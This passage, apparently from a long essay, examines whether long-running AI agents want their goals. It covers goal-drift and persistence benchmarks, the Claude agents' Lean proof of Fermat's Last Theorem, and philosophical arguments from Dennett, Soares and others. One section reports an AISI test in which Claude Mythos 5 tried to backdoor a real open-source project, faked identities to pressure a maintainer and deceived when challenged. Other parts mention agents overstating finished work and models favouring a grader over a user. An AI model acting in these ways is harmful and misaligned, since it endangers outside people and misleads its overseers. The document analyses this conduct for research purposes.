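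The same tendency can make an agent look faithful to its goal. An agent that begins well and repeats its earlier actions will stay on course under pressure as long as the right action remains the same. Its habit and its goal lead to different actions only when the task calls for a change. A long record of steady work is therefore weak evidence that an agent chooses each action to serve its goal.

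Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the 30-step pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift. They then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. In a related test where the goal changed, several models named the right goal and spent new money on the right stocks, but kept the old stocks.

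Menon and colleagues also changed the text of the goal halfway through a run to test directly whether an agent had come to hold the old goal for its own sake. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they edited the system prompt to call for low emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, so profit was not a terminal goal for them. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its standard mode kept pursuing profit.

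Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly switched goals when it could reason at length before acting, which would be odd if it had formed a lasting attachment to its old goal of making a profit. Menon and colleagues suggest that the models that failed to switch either missed the edit or gave more weight to the earlier conversation. Copying their own previous trades would also have kept them pursuing the old goal.

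A general tendency to follow the system prompt does not explain which models resist drift either. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, yet it was among the models most easily made to drift by another agent's record.

### Progress kept outside the model

If an agent's record of its own actions can lead it off course, a better record might help it stay on course. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PushBench, which tests whether an agent keeps working until it has completed a required number of valid items. In the retrieval tasks, the agent searches software projects for 10 to 100 items that fit a description. In the work-unit tasks, it must finish 3 to 20 small jobs, such as checking a field in a data file, and a job counts only when an automatic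 checker accepts it. The researchers kept the items fairly easy so that failures would mostly reflect lost persistence rather than a lack of skill.

They varied the controller, the part of the scaffold between the model and its tools. The standard controller carries out whatever the model chooses. The gated controller also prevents the run from ending before the count is complete. The tracking controller does this too, and records progress. In retrieval, it discards items the agent has already submitted and replaces a repeated search with a search of the next unseen page. In the work-unit tasks, it lists the unfinished jobs and directs the agent back to the first one.

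The table gives the share of tasks completed with the simpler of the two agent programs that Cai and colleagues used. The last column is for Letta/MemGPT, a general memory system that was not designed for counting tasks.

| Task and model | Standard | Gated | Tracking | General memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, gpt-4.1-mini | 2.8% | 8.3% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Retrieval, gpt-4.1 | 30.6% | 33.3% | 72.2% | 44.4% |
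| Retrieval, gpt-5.4 | 30.6% | 47.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Work units, gpt-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 20.8% |
| Work units, gpt-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Work units, gpt-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 25.0% | 45.8% |

The gated controller works much like the Codex feature that starts another turn whenever the agent stops too soon. By itself, it helped a little with retrieval and not at all with the work units. Agents that had to continue often repeated themselves. With gpt-4.1-mini, 87% of the items submitted under the gated controller were duplicates. The foraging agent that could not remember which corridors it had checked had the same problem, and it too had plenty of reason to keep looking.

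With tracking, retrieval success rose to between 69% and 78% across the three models and both agent programs, and the weakest model did about as well as the strongest. In these cases the scaffold clearly supplied the persistence, partly through a controller that replaces some of the model's actions with more useful ones. The scaffold also needs a checker that can judge each item during the run, which many real tasks lack.

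In retrieval, the general memory system Letta/MemGPT did not help the weakest model, but it brought gpt-5.4 level with the tracking controller. On the work units, gpt-5.4 with Letta/MemGPT scored nearly twice as high as the controller. A capable model can apparently do more of the tracking itself if it has somewhere to keep the record.

Commercial coding agents also solved fewer tasks as the number of items rose. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and Codex, running gpt-5.4, solved many of the retrieval tasks with 50 items. With 100 items, each solved only three of nine tasks, whether or not the prompt included a checklist.

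### Runaway behaviour and random error

Some agents keep increasing a quantity when they should hold it steady. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on tasks that require balance. In the simplest task, the agent must keep a level near a target. The level falls by 1 per step on average, so the agent needs to add only about 1 per step. Each unit added earns 1 point, but once the level is more than 10 units from the target, the agent loses 10 points for every unit of distance. An agent that added 5 per step would raise the level by about 4 each time, and at 15 units above the target it would gain 5 points and lose 150.

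Other tasks involved two such levels, two running totals to keep in balance, or a resource that regrows after harvesting. Each run lasted 100 steps, and the models saw their rewards throughout. In many runs they acted sensibly for tens of steps and then went wrong. Some added ever larger amounts, some served one objective and neglected the other, and some fell into a repeating cycle. These failures occurred mainly in tasks with more than one objective.

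Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the failures systematically resemble runaway optimisers. The resemblance is real, but an agent that pushes a level far past its target loses reward it can see, so it is not maximising that reward. They suggest that the escalation may be a kind of self-imitation, in which a model that had added 2, then 3, then 4 might go on to 5 and 6 because those numbers continue the sequence. They identified many of the patterns by reading logs and ran each model only ten times per task, so the study provides stronger evidence that such failures occur than of why they occur.

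Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate systematic from random failure statistically. They run a model many times on the same task and split its error:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a program has to pass one test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A model that fails every time has an error of 1, all of which comes from bias. A model that fails one run in ten has an average score of 0.9, so its squared bias is 0.01, its variance is 0.09, and its error-incoherence is 90%.

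They measured this for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their error became. Because long tasks also tend to be hard, they compared runs on the same task. The runs that happened to be longer had a much larger random share of error than the shorter ones, with similar accuracy. Larger models made less random errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were as random as those of smaller models or more so, though that trend was noisy.

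Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence makes it less likely that the models they tested had the same wrong aim in every run. But they measured incoherence by comparing separate runs, which does not show whether a model persisted within a run. An agent that adopted a different wrong aim in each run and pursued it to the end would count as highly incoherent. So would an agent with a single aim whose attempts failed in different ways.

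### What time horizons measure

The best-known record of how long agents can work usefully comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes at a fixed success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a person. Menon and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, more than tripling each year. Because the horizon is measured in human working time, an agent that runs for 25 hours does not necessarily have a 25-hour horizon.

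A longer time horizon does not necessarily mean that an agent is more persistent. Suppose an agent makes mistakes it cannot recover from at a constant rate and completes half of all eight-hour tasks. Its horizon is therefore eight hours, and it will complete about 71% of four-hour tasks and 25% of sixteen-hour tasks. If better training halves the rate of these mistakes, the horizon doubles to sixteen hours, even if the agent is no more inclined to keep trying. Better recovery from mistakes would also lengthen the horizon, and is closer to persistence in the sense meant here.

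The figure also depends on the scaffold. Chen and colleagues report that the same model can complete measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. They add that researchers dispute whether horizons are comparable across generations of models and whether benchmark results carry over to messier work.

### Eleven days on one theorem

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days to write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995. Anthropic reports that the agents succeeded, with 13 million lines of code and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

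Humans gave little direction during the run. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean apart from the single line stating the theorem. One instruction was to finish Mazur's theorem, a major component, soon. However, humans had already contributed a great deal. They chose the goal, and the agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from earlier projects. The agents therefore had to keep to a known proof through tens of thousands of steps, rather than discover one.

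Their first attempts failed when the agents, after some early success, lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The attempt that succeeded used Prove2Me, a platform for collaborative proofs that members of Columbia University's DAPLab helped to build. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Each statement points to the others that its proof relies on. Agents used this structure to decide what to prove next, and unproved statements stayed open for another attempt.

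No agent therefore had to keep the whole aim in its own context for 11 days. The open statements showed what remained, much as the tracking controller's list did in PushBench. However, this was an engineering project, not a controlled comparison. Prove2Me also made Lean run faster and helped agents find and reuse earlier results, so the shared structure should not be credited with all of the improvement.

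The agents also did much work that a list of open statements could not replace. On the ninth day, they found that one statement was false as written, corrected it, and finished proving the whole branch above it less than three hours later. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma. After the platform marked the theorem as proved, an agent told the human team that the proof still needed an independent recheck. In PushBench, by contrast, some agents reported more finished work than the checker had accepted.

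Some of the agents' working notes sound like ambition or delight. When Mazur's theorem was finished, one agent wrote, "This is the milestone the whole day was about." Such remarks are good evidence that the agents kept track of a shared milestone, but not that feelings motivated their work. Claude chose most of the published excerpts, favouring important moments and striking reactions. A model trained on human writing would also have learned how people greet a long-awaited result.

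### An attack that continued

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of several models. During one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project unconnected to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure one of the project's maintainers. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours and that the model used further deception when someone challenged it.

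AISI made the attack easier by allowing internet access and turning off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), an account on a little-known news site, quotes AISI as accepting that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". The article also cites Anthropic's count that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test, affecting real people or organisations, in 9 of 43 runs. If each run is scored as a failure or not, about 79% of the error is variance. The misconduct was therefore mostly incoherent by Hägele and colleagues' measure, even though one instance lasted 34 hours.

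AISI's researchers later replayed the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5.

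The model's answers rule out the explanation that it could not recognise the harm, but they do not prove that it was considering the harm while it was attacking. A direct question makes the harm the main subject of the text the model is reading, whereas 34 hours of work fill that text with task details. A network can contain information without using it to choose an action, as the probes of the grid-world model illustrated.

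The model may have attacked because it sincerely believed the targets were simulated. Its answers to direct questions make this less likely, because it said that attacking the targets would harm real people. They don't rule it out, since the model may have believed one thing while working and another when questioned.

Several explanations would still fit the model's conduct. It might have aimed to complete the challenge, or to do whatever it expected a grader to reward. It might also have had no overall aim, only a learned habit of getting round obstacles and a separate habit of answering moral questions well. Training could instil both habits without making either govern the other. The model's moral answers would have been a poor basis for predicting its conduct, but the conduct alone does not show which other values it held, if any.

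The attack looks like a means rather than an end in itself, because AISI had set the model a challenge and the attack was a way of meeting it. Researchers could check this by adding an easy, legitimate solution in a simulated replay. If the attacks stopped, the model had been using them as a means. To find out whether the model's end was meeting the challenge or getting a grader's approval, they could use Højmark and colleagues' method to change what the model believes graders reward.

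## Philosophical argument: wants read off behaviour

Mythos 5's behaviour is consistent with several aims, and a longer record of the same kind might not narrow them to one. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this matters less than it seems, because they take a want to be a pattern in a system's behaviour. On their view, we learn what a system wants by finding the description of its aims that best predicts what it does.

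### Predicting a chess program

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett explains the idea with a chess computer. A human opponent has three ways to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the opponent traces the machine's electrical state to its output. From the design stance, the opponent works through the program's instructions and assumes that the machine runs as designed. Both methods work in principle, but a good chess program is too complicated for either to be practical. The third way, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, is to work out the most rational move given the program's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), constraints (the rules and the position) and information, and expect the program to make that move.

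In Dennett's account, rationality means only that a system's design is optimal for certain goals under certain constraints. The account therefore treats optimisation and desire as compatible explanations of persistence. An observer who knows what a system optimises, and under which constraints, knows enough to take the intentional stance towards it.

The method rarely predicts the exact move, but it rules out most of the alternatives. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical chess position are worth considering. If there are 35 legal moves, a random guess is right about 3% of the time, and a guess among the best six is right about 17% of the time.

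In 1971, Dennett left open whether the computer really has beliefs and desires, and called its rationality "pinched and artificial" because it can only play chess. In his 1981 essay he went further, arguing that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour across a great many cases.

A lectern seems to pass this test. Suppose it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay still, as the lectern does. Dennett answers that we learn nothing from this prediction, since we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit.

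This answer seems to make wanting depend on the observer's ignorance. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. They would not need the intentional stance, which seems to imply that humans would have no wants. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. They could predict each finger movement of a stockbroker phoning in an order for 500 shares, but they would not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact.

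Even the corridor table contains a pattern of this kind. At γ = 0.9, the rule "take the 10 if enough moves are left, otherwise take the 1" reproduces every move in the table, although the table lists no rewards. Dennett grants a few crude beliefs and desires to a thermostat, so he could hardly deny that the table has a very simple want. The table still shows that persistence doesn't need a motive in addition to the pattern, but it leaves open whether the pattern is itself a simple form of wanting.

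### Soares's argument from obstacles

In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, applied a similar standard to long tasks. Language models at the time did not seem to want much, and some people asked when those who had predicted goal-seeking AI would admit their mistake. Soares replied that the models also did badly at long tasks, and that these were more or less the same fact. The argument has three premises:

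1. A long task in the real world brings obstacles that nobody can list in advance.
2. A system that wandered off towards a new target at each obstacle would not reliably finish, so a system that succeeds must keep re-aiming at the same target.
3. Re-aiming at one target despite varied obstacles is wanting in the behaviourist sense.

A system that succeeds at long tasks therefore wants something in this sense. Soares would regard an exception as a contradiction or "at least an extreme surprise".

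The first premise rests partly on the size of plans. If a project can surprise its planner 30 times, and each surprise can turn out in three ways, a complete plan needs about 206 trillion branches. Nobody can write that many down, but a system that works out what to do after each surprise has to deal with only 30 surprises. For the same reason, no chess program can list all its moves before the game starts.

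The third premise is a definition, which Soares illustrates with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague at the institute. We don't say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to describe it as having a goal, whatever was going on inside it.

Because of this definition, the conclusion adds little to what the records of long-running agents already show. The Claude agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem kept returning to the proof after setbacks, so as a group they wanted it. Soares concedes that the point seems "almost tautological".

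Soares also makes a substantive claim, that the target a system keeps re-aiming at need not be the one its trainers intended. Like Turner, Soares points to evolution, which favoured leaving descendants but gave humans desires for good food, warm nights and admiring friends, and humans then invented birth control. Soares expects an AI's targets to be a similar mix of things that correlated with success in training. A system that is good at removing obstacles might then treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

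Soares says that this second claim has even less argument behind it than the first. CoinRun provides some of the missing support, since agents rewarded only for reaching a coin learned to run right. A reader of the essay pointed out that people have tried to prevent pregnancy since ancient times, so an observer who watched early humans closely would not have concluded that they aimed to have as many descendants as possible. Behaviour can reveal a mismatch between a system's target and its training if someone observes the system in a situation where the two would lead to different behaviour.

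Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Learning to Want*, a page on the book's website, says that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to change. As in 2023, the word implies nothing about whether the AI has feelings.

The newer version adds an account of why wanting should develop gradually. *The Road to Wanting*, another page on the site, starts with a thermostat that keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it keeps running the heater, because nothing in it reacts when the reading fails to rise. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported that a digger wasp would drag a cricket to her burrow, leave it outside and go in to inspect. Each time Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and inspected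 again, up to 40 times. In another colony, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. A beaver mending a dam can probably do better, giving up on rotten twigs and looking for others of a different colour.

Natural selection favours each stage because it lets the animal overcome a wider range of obstacles. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a driver who has memorised a series of turns with one who has learned the map and can plan a route between new places. This comparison resembles Hubinger and colleagues' argument that varied tasks favour search. It also goes beyond the behaviourist definition, because a map and a method for choosing routes are inside the driver. Researchers need to look inside systems to support such a claim, as they did with the Sokoban network.

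*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review of the book from the computer science blog Computational Complexity, accepts that a clever AI set on destroying humanity could succeed, but questions the earlier step of reasoning about AI as though it had preferences. Dennett would reply that such reasoning is justified wherever it predicts better than the alternatives. Several of Soares's readers had already tried to identify where it stops predicting better.

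### Goals that a prompt can change

Paul Christiano objected that "want" changes its meaning partway through the argument that AI is dangerous. If someone asks a language model how to get X, it will propose a method, and then a way round any obstacle that appears. If it is connected to tools, it will often get X. By Soares's definition it wants X, but its user can make it want Y by typing a different prompt. Arguments that AI is dangerous need a want that people cannot redirect or test for. Christiano thinks that most of their force comes from switching between these two meanings.

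Menon and colleagues' experiment with edited prompts supports the distinction. The models that immediately switched goals had wanted profit in the behaviourist sense, but that want did not make them resist correction.

Soares's side has a good answer, which other readers partly supplied. Whether a system wants something is a separate question from whether people can control what it wants, and it would be confusing to make control part of the meaning of "want". Also, a prompt sets the goal only because training has given the model a lasting tendency to act on prompts, and by Soares's second claim this tendency may not be exactly the intended one. In Højmark and colleagues' transcript, for example, o3 put a grader's preference for even numbers above a user's request for an odd one, so the prompt controlled the model only when it matched the grader's preference.

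This answer defends the conclusion with evidence about training, which the argument from obstacles does not include, so Christiano's charge still applies to the argument as Soares wrote it. Christiano also expects more capable systems to want things, but for another reason. He thinks a system that earns high reward in many different settings is likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it, whether its tasks are long or short.

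Another reader described a system that might reach a distant outcome without aiming at it. An AI works on a six-month project, and every hour a person rates its latest actions by how well they seem to serve the final goal. The AI may aim only for the next good rating. Wu and colleagues' tool experiment suggests that such training could work, because networks rewarded at every step learned far-sighted plans when each reward reflected progress towards the final outcome. The project as a whole would return to pursuing its final goal after every setback, as Soares requires, even if the AI never aimed beyond the next hour.

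### The overturned board

In his essay, Soares says that chess programs want to win, to a degree, because they steer the board towards checkmate however the opponent moves. One reader objected that the program will do nothing to stop you if you overturn the board, swap the pieces or refuse to make its moves for it. Either the program wants to win, and we can't infer how an AI will behave in the real world from the fact that it wants something, or it doesn't, and a system can plan well without wanting.

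The best reply on Soares's behalf is that a want applies only within a certain range. A chess program receives positions and outputs moves. Within those limits it overcomes nearly everything an opponent can do, but an overturned board is outside them. *The Road to Wanting* describes Deep Blue, the IBM program that played Garry Kasparov, in these terms, as steering the chessboard. A language agent with internet access has a far wider range, so hard training on a target could teach it methods that no chess program could use. As another reader pointed out, a system trained only to avoid losing at chess might discover that the surest method is to refuse to play.

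This reply accepts the first half of the objector's dilemma but narrows the want it attributes. The chess program wants to win against any legal reply, but it is false that it wants to win whatever happens. Claims about what language agents want should be limited in the same way. The Codex agent repaired failing tests for 25 hours, which is good evidence of how it handles failing tests but very little evidence of how it would handle a user who tried to switch it off.

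### Pursuing a goal and having one

Some readers thought that Soares had confused being able to pursue a goal with having one. A system can run optimisation as a routine when needed, without that routine controlling everything it does. For example, a person can plan a friend's wedding with great persistence for six months and then stop. People can also work out how someone might destroy the world without wanting to destroy it.

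A defender of the essay replied that Soares claims only that good planning requires wanting something, not that anyone who plans for X must want X. The person who works out how to destroy the world may want to answer a question, and the wedding planner may want to please a friend.

That reply works for people because we have independent reasons to think they have lasting aims, but for a language agent it assumes the point in dispute, that a longer-lasting aim lies behind the temporary one. Another reader doubted that even most human wants have a lasting aim behind them. An apple-pie business forms when pies are profitable and dissolves without resistance when they are not, and many human desires seem to come and go in the same way. If an agent's wants are like this, it could be very persistent during a task and not resist when the task ended.

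The scaffold raises a related question about what has the goal. A language model that only answers "what should happen next?" may want nothing, while the model, its goal file and its tools together keep re-aiming at one outcome. *Decomposing Agency* points out that an agent can consist of separable parts, such as one that holds the goals and one that acts, none of which need be an agent itself. In PushBench, the tracking controller sent the model back to its unfinished jobs, so the model and controller together wanted to finish them, in Soares's sense.

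For Soares, this reply only changes where the want is located. The outcome is the same for anyone in its way, and developers have good reason to build combined systems that overcome more obstacles. But where a goal is stored matters in practice, because a person can read and edit a text file, and nobody can yet do that with a goal spread through a model's weights. The second premise requires that something keep the target fixed, and a file can do that equally well.

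### When everything maximises something

Reading wants off behaviour also runs into the problem of the lectern, in a more general form. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and an agent that maximises expected utility chooses the option whose numbers, weighted by their probabilities, have the highest average. In 2018, Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take everything that has happened to a system so far as its history h, and define

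U(h, a) = 1 if the system takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

A reward function can be chosen to fit whatever a system does, so that the system earns the maximum reward at every step. A robot whose motors follow a random-number generator maximises a function that rewards exactly the movements it makes. If the robot breaks down, the function can reward breaking down at that moment.

Not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this argument as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherent preferences and goals.

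Shah was criticising a common argument in AI safety, which starts from the idea that inconsistent preferences lead to losses. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, a cherry for a banana, and an apple for a cherry. If it starts with an apple, a trader can take it through all three swaps and leave it with the same apple and three pennies fewer. According to the argument, advanced agents will avoid such losses, so they will maximise expected utility and therefore behave as if they had goals. Shah's construction shows that maximising expected utility does not imply behaving as if one had goals.

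In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) attacks an earlier step in the argument. The theorem usually cited for that step, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four conditions. It does not mention losses or traders. One of the conditions, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

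Completeness is a stronger assumption than it seems. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Its preferences are then incomplete, and no utility function can represent them.

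A trader might try to exploit the gap. The agent can take the egg with a dollar now, or go on to a choice between the egg alone and the album. It may go on, since it does not prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, and then take the egg alone, since it does not prefer the album to the egg alone. It has then lost a dollar. But the agent can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It then takes the album and has lost nothing by its own standards. Thornley proves that an agent with this policy never has to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

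An agent that forgets what it has turned down cannot follow the policy, so Thornley's result does not apply to every agent. The result does show that an agent can avoid sure losses without maximising expected utility.

Defenders of the older argument reply that it was never meant to work by logic alone. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues against Shah that the arguments still imply a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. Another critic of Shah's essay argues that an agent could in theory prefer going round in circles, but that training that grades results will remove this preference because circles waste time. This argument is reasonable, and Shah accepts arguments of this kind. However, its conclusion rests on the fact that training rewards outcomes, and the coherence theorems contribute very little to it.

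### A measure that excludes the trivial cases

Shah's utility function works for every system because it rewards the system's own actions. An obvious restriction is to allow only utility functions about something else, such as where the cheese ends up. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds this restriction into a measure based on Dennett's intentional stance, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Under MEG, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising that function.

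Their example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese to the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse sees the cheese and moves one way. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it −1. To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, the measure considers a whole family of imperfect cheese-seekers, in which the probability of moving in direction d is

π(d) = e^(βU(d)) / (sum of the same term over both directions)

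Here U(d) is the utility of moving that way, and β sets how reliably the mouse gets what it is after. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it approaches the cheese ever more often. Each member of the family is as random as it can be for its level of success, so it contains no assumptions beyond the goal. The score is

MEG = highest average of ln π(actual move) − ln(1/2)

where the highest average is over all values of β. The second term is what a coin toss would score as a prediction.

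Suppose the mouse approaches the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. A 50/50 prediction averages −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. The formula gives other mice the following scores, first for the cheese and then for the kind of utility function that Shah constructed.

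| How the mouse moves | Goal-directedness towards the cheese | Towards its own moves, given where the cheese is |
|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.69 |
| At random | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that always goes left is the lectern of this example. Anyone can invent a utility function that its moves maximise, but a desire for cheese, or for avoiding cheese, predicts its moves no better than a coin. (A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score 0.69, because the measure treats reliable avoidance as equally goal-directed.)

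The maximum score grows with the number of decisions. It is 0.69 for one choice between two directions and about 13.9 for twenty such choices. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal over pure chance, which explains why a long run of well-aimed actions impresses people more than a single one. An easy target provides less evidence. When they enlarged the goal area on a small grid with a cliff, the best policy's score for reaching it fell, since more policies could now do well.

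They also prove that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier outcome must be at least as high as its score for the later one. For example, a worker might be able to affect next month's rent only through this month's pay. Even if the worker cares only about the rent, their score for the pay will be at least as high. In such cases, an observer cannot tell from the measure, or from the same behaviour alone, whether an outcome is a terminal goal or only a means to one.

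The measure has further limits that matter for long-running agents. Researchers must choose which goal to test for and may not think of the one the system has, so a low score is weak evidence that it has no goals. The measure is also useless for a language model's own text, because with a flexible enough utility function any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own outputs. The score applies only to the situations tested, so measurements on CoinRun's training levels could hardly have distinguished the two possible goals. MacDermott and colleagues suggest intervening on the environment to separate true goals from accidental ones, as moving the coin did.

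### In the eye of the beholder

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score shows only how well a system fits the model the researcher chose.

Some of their objections rely on odd cases. If there is no cheese in the grid, all behaviour is equally good at getting it, so a mouse searching for cheese scores the same as one wandering about. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, a mouse that wants the black hole scores no higher than one that doesn't. MEG is zero in both cases, which is right for a measure of evidence, because behaviour can't reveal what the mouse wants when no choice makes any difference.

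Their objection that behaviour doesn't settle the details of a want is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may want to eat now or to secure the cheese for later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Experiments can distinguish some of these wants, for instance by replacing the cheese with another food, but each experiment leaves finer distinctions untested.

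If a second mouse also wants the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese might have a poor sense of smell or be bluffing. The standard methods for such cases become unmanageable as the number of choices grows, which would rule out an exact score for dozens of agents working on one proof.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because very different weights can serve the same goal. They allow that the classifiers might be at fault. Another weakness is that they compared raw weights across many networks, whereas Bush and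 colleagues read plans from the activity of one network and redirected the agent by changing those plans.

They claim that Dennett supports them, because several descriptions of a system's goals can be equally valid if each predicts well. Dennett does allow for such ties, and accepts that in some cases there is no fact about exactly what a person wants. But *True Believers* treats it as an objective fact how well each description predicts, and whether two descriptions tie. MEG fits that position, since the researcher chooses whether to test for cheese as a goal but doesn't choose the mouse's score of 0.19.

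Rajcic and Søgaard propose replacing measurement with watching agents in realistic simulations and recording features such as persistence, without attributing goals. This would serve many safety purposes, and the replays of the Mythos 5 attack were a step towards it. Developers would still have to decide which situations to simulate, and guessing the agent's goals is one of the few ways to choose.

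Dennett's thermostat example suggests that the problem of detail shrinks as systems become more capable. There is little reason to say that a simple thermostat wants a warm room, since the same device, connected differently, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Each added ability, such as seeing people shivering, working out that Winnipeg is cold in December, or shopping around for cheaper fuel, leaves fewer other jobs that would suit it, until heating a room is practically the only description that fits. These additions also make its internal workings far more complicated, so the test of behaviour ends up restricting what kind of mechanism could pass it.

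## Philosophical argument: what more a desire might need

Dennett holds that a system's inner workings matter only because it could not behave in the right way without them. Other philosophers hold that those workings, or the history that produced them, are part of what a desire is. They can therefore deny that a system wants an outcome even if it pursues that outcome despite every setback.

Philosophers can also attribute desires to systems that keep failing to satisfy them. Robert Stalnaker holds that a person wants something if they tend to act in ways that would achieve it if their beliefs were true. Suppose an agent edits the same file all day because it wrongly believes that the fault in a program is there. It may well want to repair the program by Stalnaker's definition, but not in Soares's sense, because it does not reliably repair it.

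### Sentences in the role of desires

In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents have beliefs and desires by Stalnaker's definition and by most others. The most demanding view they examine closely is representationalism, on which a desire is an inner state that has content and helps to cause action. Jerry Fodor's version requires that these states have meanings and causal powers, and that everyday generalisations about beliefs and desires are largely true of them. For example, people who want something tend to do what they believe will get it. The corridor table fails because it contains the words "left" and "right" but nothing that means the reward of 10.

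Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues filled with language agents in 2023. Each agent has a file of English sentences about what it has observed and what it wants. A language model reads the relevant sentences and writes a plan for the next day, which the agent can revise as things happen. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what they would like to do, and worked their answers into the plans. The sentence about the party has a meaning, it changes what the agent does, and it combines with sentences about the town much as a desire combines with beliefs.

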